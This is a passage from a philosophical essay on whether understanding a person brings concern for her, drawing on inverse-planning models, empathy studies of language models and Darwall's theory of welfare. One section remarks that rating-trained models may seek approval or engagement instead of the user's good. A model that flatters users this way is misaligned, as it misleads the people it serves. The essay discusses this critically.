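In another of Gordon's examples, he and a rival are competing for an award, and he sees her looking elated near a list of the winners. He would be pleased to see his own name there, but he automatically considers the list from her point of view and realises that she has seen hers. He may understand her delight while being disappointed by it.

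Gordon's version of simulation suggests one way that understanding might bring concern. He thinks an observer starts by treating the facts as the same for everyone, and makes corrections only when this fails to explain what someone does. For example, if a man steps around a puddle, the observer thinks about the puddle, not his beliefs. If he walks straight into it, she realises that he didn't know it was there. In a message that Gordon quotes, Saxe agrees and adds that people usually explain actions by what is valuable or good rather than by desires. So the observer may begin by assuming that Ana is going towards something good, and people tend to support what they think is good.

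This assumption might well make observers friendlier, but it is a judgement about music, not about Ana. The violinist who hopes to take Ana's chair wants it because she also thinks that playing is good.

### One representation and three observers

A small calculation shows how observers with the same understanding of Ana can act differently. Before she moves, the observer thinks that she is equally likely to want the music room or the clinic. If she wants the music room, she steps towards it with probability 0.8. If she wants the clinic, she steps towards the music room with probability 0.2, perhaps to avoid a trolley. When the observer sees the step, Bayes' rule gives the probability that Ana wants the music room:

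(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The 0.8 and 0.2 could come from a theory of how people plan. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a formula in which an action becomes exponentially less likely as its plan becomes more demanding. A step the wrong way makes Ana's walk two steps longer than a step the right way, because she has to come back. If each extra step halves the likelihood of an action, she is four times as likely to step the right way as the wrong way.

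The music room's heavy door is shut. Having it opened is worth 1 to Ana if she wants to go in and 0 if she doesn't. The effort of opening it subtracts 0.2 from the value to the observer. If *w* is the weight the observer puts on Ana's goals, the expected value to the observer of opening the door is 0.8*w* − 0.2, and the value of doing nothing is 0.

The second column of the table shows the results for a helper, a bystander and an opponent. In the third column, the door is already open, and closing it would take 0.2 from the observer and, if Ana wants to go in, 1 from her.

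| Weight on Ana's goals | Value of opening a shut door | Value of closing an open door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (helper) | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| 0 (bystander) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| −1 (opponent) | −1.0 | 0.6 |

The helper opens the shut door, the opponent closes the open one, and the bystander does neither, though all three assign a probability of 0.8 to Ana wanting the music room. Watching her more closely wouldn't make them act alike. If she takes a second step towards the music room, and the same probabilities apply, that probability rises to about 0.94. Opening the door is then worth about 0.74 to the helper, and closing it is worth the same to the opponent.

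Ullman, Baker and colleagues introduced the idea of a weight on another agent's goals in *Help or Hinder* (2009) to explain how people, including infants, can tell whether one figure is helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes a version with two characters, a robot and a piece of cheese. The robot receives a bonus equal to the cheese's reward multiplied by a weight, which is positive if the robot is helping, negative if it is hindering, and zero if it is neutral.

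Someone watching the observer can use inverse planning to infer the weight. *PHASE* (2021) uses videos to jointly infer figures' goals and the weights they place on one another's goals. When one figure hinders another, it is often unclear which goal it is blocking after they make contact, so an earlier part of the video, in which a figure moves freely, can be more informative. The weight can also be hard to infer in Ana's corridor. When the door is shut, the bystander and the opponent both leave it shut, so nobody can tell them apart until the door is open.

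People who do nothing may still want Ana to get in. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) counts both physical effort and discomfort against doing something together, and the discomfort depends on the relationship between the people. The colleague who can't stand the sight of Ana's bandage might give her goals full weight. But if going near her causes him 0.9 in discomfort, on top of the 0.2 in effort, opening the door is worth −0.3 to him, and he stays away.

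*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) presents an assistant that infers a person's goal from her words and actions in order to help her. A spectator who assumes that the two are working together can treat the assistant's actions as further evidence of the goal, but the assistant must not, because it would then become more confident about Ana's goal merely by opening a door for her. An opponent inferring her goal would also have to exclude its own actions as evidence.

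### What the example leaves out

The example shows that someone can coherently represent a goal and put any weight on it. But it assumes that the weight is independent of the probability, so it can't show that the two are independent in human beings. A philosopher who thinks that understanding brings concern could say that real people who understand Ana well enough always come to put positive weight on her goals.

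A weight of 1 isn't concern, either. It makes the observer promote Ana's goals whether or not they are good for her. If Ana wants to get into the music room to practise with a hand her surgeon has told her to rest, the observer opens the door anyway. Someone concerned for her wellbeing might hesitate. A model of concern would also need a number for how well Ana's life goes, which an observer can't infer from the direction she walks.

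From across the corridor, paid help looks the same as concern. A porter who puts no weight on Ana's goals but earns 0.5 for each door he opens will open hers, because he makes a profit of 0.3. An indifferent person can also hinder for money, and this describes Ana's investigator better than a weight of −1 does. The investigator doesn't want her to fail, and would presumably have made a generous offer if that had saved the company money. One could tell the paid porter from one who cares about Ana's goals by stopping his pay and seeing whether he still opens the door, which is Batson's method with Carol in another setting.

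An agent that gives positive weight to another's goal can be either a friend or a trading partner. *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (2021) describes agents that can relate to one another in five ways, including cooperation, conflict, competition and exchange. To make one agent exchange favours with another, the researchers add a copy of the other's goal to the first agent's rewards, with a small positive weight. People who watched the agents' behaviour recognised the intended kind of interaction.

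A person can also use a representation of someone else's goal without caring whether that goal is met. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, agents learn from others by inferring what they want and believe. Similarly, a new patient who is looking for a piano and infers that Ana wants to play one could follow her down the corridor without caring whether she ever plays again.

The observers represent only where Ana wants to go and how much getting there is worth to her. They don't represent what it is like for her to hear other people rehearse, or why she still talks about her playing in the present tense. So the example shows that mindreading can occur without concern, but it gives much less reason to think that recognition can.

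### Denham's doubt about understanding without engagement

Denham distinguishes conceptual from empathic representations of another person's pain. Someone can represent the pain conceptually in any amount of detail without being moved at all. An empathic representation shares some of the pain's character, including its power to motivate, and is therefore somewhat painful itself. The observers in the corridor have only a conceptual representation.

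At the end of her essay, Denham doubts whether concern without any empathic engagement is fully intelligible, though she has assumed throughout that it is. She grants Wittgenstein's point that we see the fury in a man's face by looking at him, without consulting our own feelings. But perhaps we can see it only if we are already engaged with his inner life. Seeing him as a fellow subject may already mean sharing in what moves him, including motives that oppose ours. She suggests that people may have to learn that they are separate from one another, rather than learn that they have something in common.

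Denham's version of the doubt is about concern without engagement. It extends to understanding only if understanding Ana requires seeing her as a fellow subject. That requirement is plausible for recognition, since someone who thought of Ana as a thing that moves towards rooms could hardly appreciate what playing means to her. If Denham is right, people begin engaged with others, rather than as bystanders who need a reason to care, and someone like the investigator has learned to hold back.

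But being engaged with someone is different from being concerned for her. Denham allows that we can share in motivations contrary to our own, and a cruel man is thoroughly engaged with his victim's inner life. So her doubt applies mainly to the bystander and much less to the opponent. She presents it as a possibility, and she would need more argument to show that detached understanding is unintelligible and not just unusual. The doubt does suggest that a machine that had never been engaged with anyone might not understand people the way they understand each other.

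### How language models perform on tests of empathy

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to produce their own. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave 11 of them psychological tests designed for people. One used short stories about misunderstandings, white lies, double bluffs and persuasion. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) had perfect scores, but they were compared with children of 12 or younger. On a second test, about which emotion a situation would cause, GPT-4o answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly, and psychology students at the University of Sydney answered 71 per cent. On a third, about emotions in photographs of eyes, GPT-4o averaged 83 per cent and master's students in Milan 67 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet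 scored 40 per cent on the same test.

These tests have right answers, so the results are reasonable evidence of mindreading. The models date from 2024, and their replacements may do better. Like the tests that psychopathic prisoners took, these tests are weaker evidence of recognition, because naming the emotion that a lost career would cause is different from appreciating what Ana has lost.

Williams and Rosman measured affective empathy with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks people about their responses to others. GPT-4o scored 14, compared with about 45 for psychology undergraduates. Five of the models scored 0. The researchers conclude that language models are strong in cognitive empathy and weak in affective empathy.

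The second half of this conclusion is much less secure. A questionnaire about feelings assumes that the respondent has feelings and can report them. A person who ticks "often" beside a statement about being upset by others' misfortunes can be wrong or dishonest, but she usually has some experience to go on. A language model's answer depends on its training, including how it was trained to describe itself. It would score low if developers trained it to say that it has no feelings and high if they trained it to say that it is deeply moved, but neither score would show whether it felt anything. A score of exactly 0 may mean only that a model gave no usable answers.

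### What researchers find inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity without relying on its self-reports. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) studied a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as it processed 4,000 short descriptions of emotional situations, such as a dented car door or a mother's death. Each description had one of ten labels, such as "furious" or "lonely". They trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the activity in one layer, and tested it on descriptions it had not seen. At the best layer, it labelled 63.6 per cent of them correctly, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

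Much of that success could come from obvious emotion words, since a description that contains "scared" is easy to classify. A classifier that used only the words was right 54.6 per cent of the time. The model's internal activity added about nine percentage points, which suggests that this activity represents something about the user's emotion beyond the words. As the model wrote a reply, it also gave emotional parts of the user's message 1.89 times as much attention as other parts. "Attention" here means the numbers that determine how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text. The researchers say these numbers don't show what caused the reply.

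Bollepally and colleagues define affective empathy as responding appropriately to someone's emotion, which doesn't require sharing it. They found that the model's replies resembled the user's emotion less than the user's own message did, especially when the user was angry. This is poor evidence of affective empathy in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't show that concern is missing. If Ana is furious with the insurer, a concerned friend may answer calmly, so the friend's reply will express less anger than Ana's message.

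The study supports the claim that a machine can carry information about a user's feelings. As in the corridor, that information doesn't determine what the machine does with it. A model that detects that Ana is lonely could suggest that she call her desk partner, or it could sell her a subscription.

### What people think they see in a reply

Readers often attribute concern to text that a model has written. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked 641 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, texts advising a friend whose relationship might be ending. People had written half of the texts, and GPT-4 had written the other half. Some participants were told that the author was human and some that it was an AI, regardless of who had written the text, while others were told nothing about the author. The table gives the average ratings across all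 three groups, except for shared feeling, where it gives the range of the group averages.

| What the author seemed to do | Human-written | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the friend's emotional state | 3.56 | 4.08 |
| Feel similar emotions or know similar situations | 3.31 to 3.47 | 3.23 to 3.34 |
| Want to engage empathetically | 3.92 | 4.23 |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. So readers thought GPT-4's advice showed more understanding and more motivation, but not more shared feeling. Telling them that an AI had written the advice lowered the ratings only slightly, and the drop was not significant.

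The ratings measure what readers attribute to an author, and are weak evidence of what the author has. The researchers had chosen texts that earlier readers found most human, and GPT-4 had written its texts under instructions to seem human. The researchers had also told the human authors to write to a friend in a specified situation, so there may have been no real friend for them to be concerned about. Readers still gave them nearly 4 out of 5 for motivation. Evidently, a person or a machine can easily write kind words without concern for anyone in particular.

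Festor and colleagues review other studies in which the source mattered more. In one, people described a difficult experience of their own and received replies from Bing Chat or another person. Bing Chat's replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, provided they believed that a human had written them. In another, people found a reply less empathic when they thought it came from an AI, mainly because they thought it lacked shared feeling and motivation, and they were willing to wait much longer for a human reply. These participants had described their own troubles, while Festor's were judging advice meant for someone else. That may explain part of the difference, since someone in trouble has more reason to care whether anybody means what the reply says.

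### Whether trained helpfulness is concern

Suppose developers train a model to benefit its users, and it does so reliably. When Ana asks whether she can practise tonight, it asks what her surgeon said. It tells her to rest the hand even though she hopes for a different answer, and it would do the same if she never thanked it or came back. Some would say the model is concerned for Ana, and others that it only behaves as a concerned person would.

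The argument that a machine can have concern starts from the view, common in the philosophy of mind, that a mental state is defined by what it does. Nichols describes his concern mechanism in much this way, as something that turns the thought of someone's distress into a motive to help. If a machine has a state that does this, a defender can say that the machine has concern, whatever it is made of. The machine's disposition came from training, but that is no objection. Evolution gave parents a disposition to look after their young, and Slote thinks that parents train children to care about others, yet people don't usually call either kind of concern an imitation.

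Those who deny that the model is concerned can point out that the mechanism in Nichols's account produces a *feeling*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes sympathy as an emotion one feels from the perspective of somebody who cares. If concern means wanting things to go well for Ana for her own sake and having the feelings that go with that desire, a model with no feelings has at most the desire. It would resemble Ana's retired agent, who still wants her to flourish but would not be sad for her if she failed.

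A defender might reply that feelings also affect what people do. Worry keeps a friend checking on Ana, and sadness makes the friend reconsider what she could have done. The agent does neither, which may be why his wish seems hollow. If a model had states with these effects, it would be less like the agent and more like the friend. The other side will answer that these states might still not feel like anything to the model. There is no agreed test for that, and the model's descriptions of itself can't settle it.

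The two sides also need to know what the model wants, if it wants anything. Developers often train models by rewarding replies that people rate highly, and such a model might learn to seek approval instead of the user's good. Festor and colleagues say that many AI tools aim to maximise engagement and often produce overly empathic replies. One can test for this difference with cases where the reply that would please the user isn't the one that would benefit her, such as Ana's question about practising tonight. If the model tells her to go ahead because that will please her, it isn't concerned for her on either view. If it advises rest, it has passed a test of whether it promotes her good, but the two sides still disagree about whether concern requires feeling.

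Whichever side is right, representing a person's goals doesn't require concern. Developers could train the same model to sell insurance, and it would need to work out what Ana wants just as well. Denham might still doubt that such a model sees Ana as a fellow subject. Gularte could add that a machine without experiences can't fully understand suffering, so its indifference, like a psychopath's, wouldn't refute the claim that full understanding involves concern.

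## When concern for wellbeing and understanding of a person's outlook conflict

Suppose Ana has the second operation and it partly works. She can play again, but her surgeon says two more seasons in the orchestra will ruin the joints in two of her fingers. After that she won't be able to play at all, and she will have trouble holding a cup or buttoning a coat. If she stops now, her hand will stay good enough for almost everything except the violin. Ana wants the two seasons. She hasn't told the orchestra about the warning, and her friend could end her playing by calling the manager.

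Concern for Ana's wellbeing seems to favour the call. But the friend understands what playing means to Ana and can see that the call would take away what Ana values most. Making the call would be paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for her own good. Whether the friend should make it depends on what is good for Ana and on whether her good should settle the matter.

### Darwall's theory of a person's good

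In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall proposes that what is good for a person is what one should want for her insofar as one cares about her. He calls this the rational care theory of welfare. It is a theory of what "good for her" means, so it doesn't list the things that are good for people.

Darwall rejects many philosophers' assumption that a person's good must give *her* reasons to act. A depressed person who sees no reason to pursue her own good is mistaken, but she doesn't contradict herself. Someone who cares about her, however, is committed to treating her good as a reason. Darwall compares this to having an aim. A traveller who means to catch a train must either set off for the station or give up the aim, and someone who cares about her must either let her good guide him or stop caring. Her good is a reason because she is worth caring about, which people who care about her already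 take for granted. If his caring were what made it a reason, the reason would disappear when he stopped.

On this theory, a person's good differs from what she values. Darwall argues that if the two were the same, nobody could make herself worse off overall by pursuing her values, and self-sacrifice would be impossible except through weakness of will. He mentions things he tries to provide for his children that may benefit them only decades after his death. Ana could likewise say that stopping would be better for her but that she wants to play anyway.

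Darwall also holds that the best life for a person consists of activities in which she appreciates things of real worth. His example is listening with full attention to a moving performance of Samuel Barber's "Knoxville: Summer of 1915". An orchestral violinist spends her working life on such activities. So if Darwall is right, a friend who cares about Ana should want her to have both the music and a working hand, and has to weigh one against the other when considering whether she should stop playing.

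Two friends could agree on every medical fact and still weigh these differently. Darwall supports his theory with a similar disagreement. In his example, a novelist happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. Two people who know this can still disagree about whether the belief is good for him, and Darwall thinks they can only be disagreeing about what to want for the novelist's sake.

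Ana's love of playing therefore counts towards her good only to the extent that playing benefits her. If two seasons of playing would benefit her less than thirty years with a healthy hand, her preference for playing doesn't change that.

### Objections to the theory

In a review of the book, Christopher Heathwood (2003) objects that Darwall has the explanation backwards. Most people would say that the friend should want Ana to keep the use of her hand because that is good for Ana. On Darwall's theory, it is good for Ana because someone who cares about her should want it. Darwall answers that "good for" is already an evaluative term, as the case of the novelist shows, and that the only evaluation it could plausibly express is about what to want for someone's sake. Heathwood replies that an evaluative fact can also explain what we should do. For example, if an outcome would be good, that is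 a reason to bring it about. This seems right, and it leaves Darwall without a strong argument for his order of explanation.

Heathwood also asks what caring is. If caring about Ana means, by definition, being disposed to want her to fare well, then Darwall has defined welfare in terms of care and care in terms of welfare. Otherwise, someone could care deeply about Ana with no desire for her to fare well. Heathwood thinks this is as inconceivable as a married bachelor. Darwall says he doesn't need a definition, because care is a natural psychological state that we can recognise and refer to without one. This avoids the circularity, but it doesn't explain why care without any interest in welfare seems inconceivable.

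In *Darwall on Rational Care*, published in the journal *Utilitas*, Raz (2006) agrees with much of Darwall's book. He accepts that a good life need not satisfy a person's desires, that people can knowingly sacrifice their own good for goals worth pursuing, and that their wellbeing is worth promoting because they are valuable in themselves. Someone can believe all of this without defining welfare in terms of care, so even if Darwall is right about self-sacrifice, that doesn't establish his definition.

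In *Darwall on Welfare as Rational Care* (2006), James Griffin doubts Darwall's assumption that "welfare", "interest", "benefit" and the Greek *eudaimonia* all name one thing. Ana's case makes this doubt seem reasonable. The surgeon who says that playing is against her interests and a biographer who said that those two seasons made her life a better one could both be right, because the surgeon may mean something narrower.

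In *Deconstructing Welfare*, Wolf (2006) points out that Darwall's account of what "good for" means is logically independent of his account of the good life. The friend could therefore accept the definition and still think that comfort and health matter more for Ana than music does, so she needs more than the definition to decide whether to make the call.

In *Reply to Griffin, Raz, and Wolf*, Darwall (2006) discussed his critics' questions about the concept of welfare separately from those about care. His book already contains a partial answer to Wolf. There he agrees that the two accounts are distinct and claims only that they support each other. When we care about someone, her benefiting seems to us good in itself, not just good from her point of view or ours. So he thinks it unsurprising that we want her to be in touch with things, such as beauty, whose goodness also doesn't depend on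 anyone's point of view. The parallel is suggestive, but someone could easily think it good in itself for Ana to be comfortable.

People who care about someone also seem to want things for her sake that aren't good for her. Suppose a prisoner could go free by betraying her friends. Her parents may hope, for her sake, that she holds out, even though prison is making her life worse. If they are right to hope this out of care for her, Darwall's theory implies that holding out is good for her and therefore not a sacrifice. Darwall could plausibly reply that they hope for it out of respect rather than care, since he thinks respect is a separate way of valuing a person.

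### Respecting Ana's choice

Darwall says that caring for someone means relating to her as a being with a welfare, while respecting her means relating to her as a being with a dignity, which limits what others may do to her. Respect requires attention to what she herself considers good. When a toddler refuses broccoli, his refusal matters to a caring parent only because eating it would upset him or harm him in some other way. Once he is a competent adult, his will matters in its own right, and a parent who still considers only his good is being paternalistic in the bad sense. Even if we are right that someone's habits are unhealthy, respect can be a reason not to put undue pressure on her to change them.

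If so, the friend has a reason not to call the manager even if stopping would be better for Ana. Darwall adds that the respect we demand from others requires empathy, meaning seeing things from the other person's standpoint. Understanding therefore matters in deciding what to do, because the friend can't take account of what Ana considers good without some idea of what it is.

In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy*, Slote ties respect more closely to empathy. Roughly, he says we respect someone if and only if we show appropriate empathic concern in our dealings with her. He describes parents who live through their children and tell a child who has other plans, "you don't really want to do that". These parents are too involved to notice that the child's wishes differ from their own, so they fail to respect the child. But Slote thinks a parent taking a frightened child to the doctor can share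 the child's fear, be visibly upset, and still insist on going without showing disrespect.

John Cottingham objects, in *Empathy and Ethics*, that respecting people means allowing them to pursue their projects "even when you utterly fail to empathize with them". He thinks tolerance is most admirable when someone has tried hard to understand and is still baffled or repelled. Slote would find this respect incomplete, since he argues in *Care Ethics and Liberalism* that a person who lets others worship freely but despises their religion doesn't fully respect them.

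Slote may be right that such tolerance is a rather cold form of respect, but Cottingham seems right about what Ana is owed. A friend who never understood why anyone would trade a hand for two seasons would still have respected Ana's decision by not making the call. Making it would have failed to respect her decision, even if the friend had understood perfectly and wept first. Slote uses the visit to the doctor as a case about children and discusses adults separately. If the same test applied to Ana, it would give too much weight to the friend's tears.

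Slote has another way to accommodate Ana's choice. As Blum explains in a review of the book, Slote treats autonomy (making and acting on one's own decisions) as part of a person's good, so anyone who cares about Ana must also care about her deciding for herself. But if autonomy is only one part of her good, a large enough benefit to the rest could outweigh it, and the friend might still conclude that she should call. Blum doubts more generally that care and respect for rights would ever call for exactly the same actions.

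In *Care Ethics and Liberalism*, Slote argues that welfare should sometimes outweigh autonomy. He criticises judges who have hesitated to issue restraining orders against violent husbands out of regard for the men's freedom of movement. This is persuasive, but the orders protect the men's wives. Ana's playing endangers only her own hand, so stopping her would need a different argument.

John Kultgen argues in *Autonomy and intervention* (1995) that autonomy is a basic good but not the only one, and that we must sometimes intervene to protect people from grave harms. Losing the use of two fingers is probably a grave harm. But Ana has heard the surgeon and knows what she is choosing, so the case for intervening is weaker than it would be if she had misunderstood him.

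Requiring a person to endorse the care she receives may not be enough to rule out paternalism. According to Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, Eva Kittay argues that care is good only if the recipient endorses its benefits, explicitly or implicitly. Engster thinks this doesn't reliably distinguish good care from bad, or protect people effectively against abuse. A bullied patient may thank her carers. Ana might be glad at sixty that someone stopped her, but that wouldn't show that it was right to deceive or coerce her now. Engster prefers an objective standard based on Darwall's theory, with attentiveness, responsiveness and respect added. These additions matter in Ana's case because Darwall defines welfare without specifying who should make the decision.

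### Bloom and Prinz on shared feeling

The friend might try to decide by sharing Ana's feelings. In a 2014 essay in Boston Review, Paul Bloom argues that this is a poor way to make moral decisions. We share feelings more readily with attractive people and people like ourselves, and we respond more strongly to one person we know about than to a hundred we don't. Someone guided by shared feeling might oppose a vaccination programme because they feel for the child who is crying now and can't yet identify the children it would save.

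Bloom once thought that empathy did more good in close relationships, but he now doubts this too. An older relative of his who has cancer benefits most from doctors who listen and understand his situation but stay calm when he is anxious. Sharing distress is also exhausting. While his brain was being scanned, the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard meditated on compassion for suffering people and described a warm, positive state. When he tried to share their suffering instead, he soon found it intolerable. Ricard is an unusual man, but Tania Singer's group found something similar in other people. Training in sharing others' suffering made participants feel worse, while training in compassion improved their mood.

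In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) argues that moral judgement doesn't depend on shared feeling. Someone who admires a generous act isn't sharing the recipient's gratitude or the giver's pity. We can condemn a pickpocket whose victim hasn't noticed the theft, and we can condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone who suffers from it. Prinz also thinks children can learn without empathy that hurting people is wrong, because punishment makes them afraid, sad or ashamed, and they imitate adults' outrage.

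Prinz cites evidence that empathy motivates people to help only when helping requires little sacrifice. Guilt, anger and the prospect of feeling proud also motivate people to act, even for groups too large or distant to empathize with. He accepts that Batson's participants helped more when they felt for a victim, but suspects that expected guilt and reward together explain this.

These are objections to affective empathy, and both men recommend concern. Bloom says someone can want to help a friend whose child has drowned without feeling the same anguish. Prinz imagines watching a drug addict take another dose. Empathy with her euphoria might make us happy, while concern would make us worry. He thinks concern is a better guide than empathy. But he doesn't consider it a foundation for morality, because we often become concerned for a person only after judging that someone has wronged her.

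Ana's desk partner could easily be in a similar position. After a good concert she shares Ana's elation and can't imagine anyone wanting Ana to stop, but after the next appointment with the surgeon she shares Ana's dread and wishes Ana had stopped a month ago. Ana's settled view of what the two seasons are worth may not have changed. Someone who understood that view could appreciate it on both days without sharing either mood, so this objection to shared feeling doesn't apply to recognition.

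### Replies to Bloom and Prinz

The psychologist Marianne LaFrance, in a reply also published in Boston Review, complains that Bloom leaves out perspective-taking. People tend to explain their own actions by their circumstances and other people's by their personalities. A woman says she bought a house for its office and bar, while an observer says she bought it because she is a workaholic who likes company. Denis Regan and Judith Totten showed students a videotape of two women getting acquainted. Students told to imagine how one of the women felt were more likely than others to explain her behaviour by her situation.

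This matters for Ana because a friend who attributes her decision to stubbornness will try to talk her out of being stubborn. If the friend looked at Ana's circumstances, she might find that the orchestra is about to perform a piece Ana has waited fifteen years to play. But LaFrance's reply has limited force as an objection to Bloom. Bloom distinguishes understanding people from sharing their feelings, and his relative's doctors do well partly because they understand their patient. Regan and Totten's instructions asked students to imagine feelings as well as circumstances, so their experiment doesn't show what thinking about circumstances would do by itself.

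Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, defend empathy more directly. They accept that it favours people who are near and familiar and is insensitive to the number of people suffering. But they think we can correct it, because we can imagine people's feelings deliberately as well as automatically. For example, a man who avoids a beggar for being dirty can realise that dirt doesn't make suffering matter less, and then make himself imagine the beggar's day. When many people are suffering, he can imagine one person's suffering and remind himself that everyone else's is just as real. They expect this to make him more concerned, though still less than he ideally should be.

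Persson and Savulescu also argue that Bloom and Prinz can't escape bias by turning to concern, which also favours people near us and single victims. They think concern has these biases because it depends on empathy. We can pull a stranger out of the path of a bus without imagining anything, they say, but perhaps only because imagining people's feelings in the past gave us a habit of helping. They also find it odd that Prinz says empathy hardly motivates us but complains that it makes us move one patient ahead of others in greater need.

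Persson and Savulescu, however, use "empathy" to mean imagining a feeling without having it, which is a kind of perspective-taking. So they are not quite defending what Bloom and Prinz attack. Their claim that imagining produces concern is also uncertain, since instructions to imagine someone's feelings added little concern in McAuliffe's meta-analysis. They could fairly answer that a deliberate effort to imagine someone's feelings should matter most when we wouldn't otherwise do it.

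Bloom and Persson and Savulescu disagree fairly little in practice. Bloom compares empathy to anger, which he would want his child to have in moderation and under the control of reason. Persson and Savulescu say much the same about empathy, and agree that too much of it can leave people exhausted and unable to help.

Persson and Savulescu's most useful point for Ana is that people imagine pain later today vividly and pain next year faintly, although next year's pain will be just as real when it comes. They recommend deliberately imagining the distant pain. Ana can easily picture next season, but she may hardly have pictured being sixty and unable to button her coat on a winter morning. Her friend can ask her to try. If Ana does and still wants to play, the friend will have less reason to think that she is only being short-sighted.

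### What each attitude misses

If the friend had only concern for Ana's wellbeing, she might compare a working hand with a ruined one and make the call. She would overlook much of what the call would do to Ana, because she would see Ana's career as a job that was easy to replace. Even if she counted music among the benefits, she might treat it as something Ana could get from listening to recordings. She would take Ana's protests as a sign of distress and would probably comfort her, when Ana wanted her to understand the objection.

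Someone who only understood Ana could make a different mistake. The older violinist might see at once why Ana thinks two seasons are worth the damage to her hand, and be so absorbed in Ana's outlook that she never asks whether Ana has overlooked anything. Ana is thinking about the music and may have given little thought to how she will live afterward. An indifferent person could understand Ana just as well and have no reason to raise this. Someone who was also concerned for her would ask who will help with the buttons, and whether the orchestra would let her play fewer concerts to spare the hand a little.
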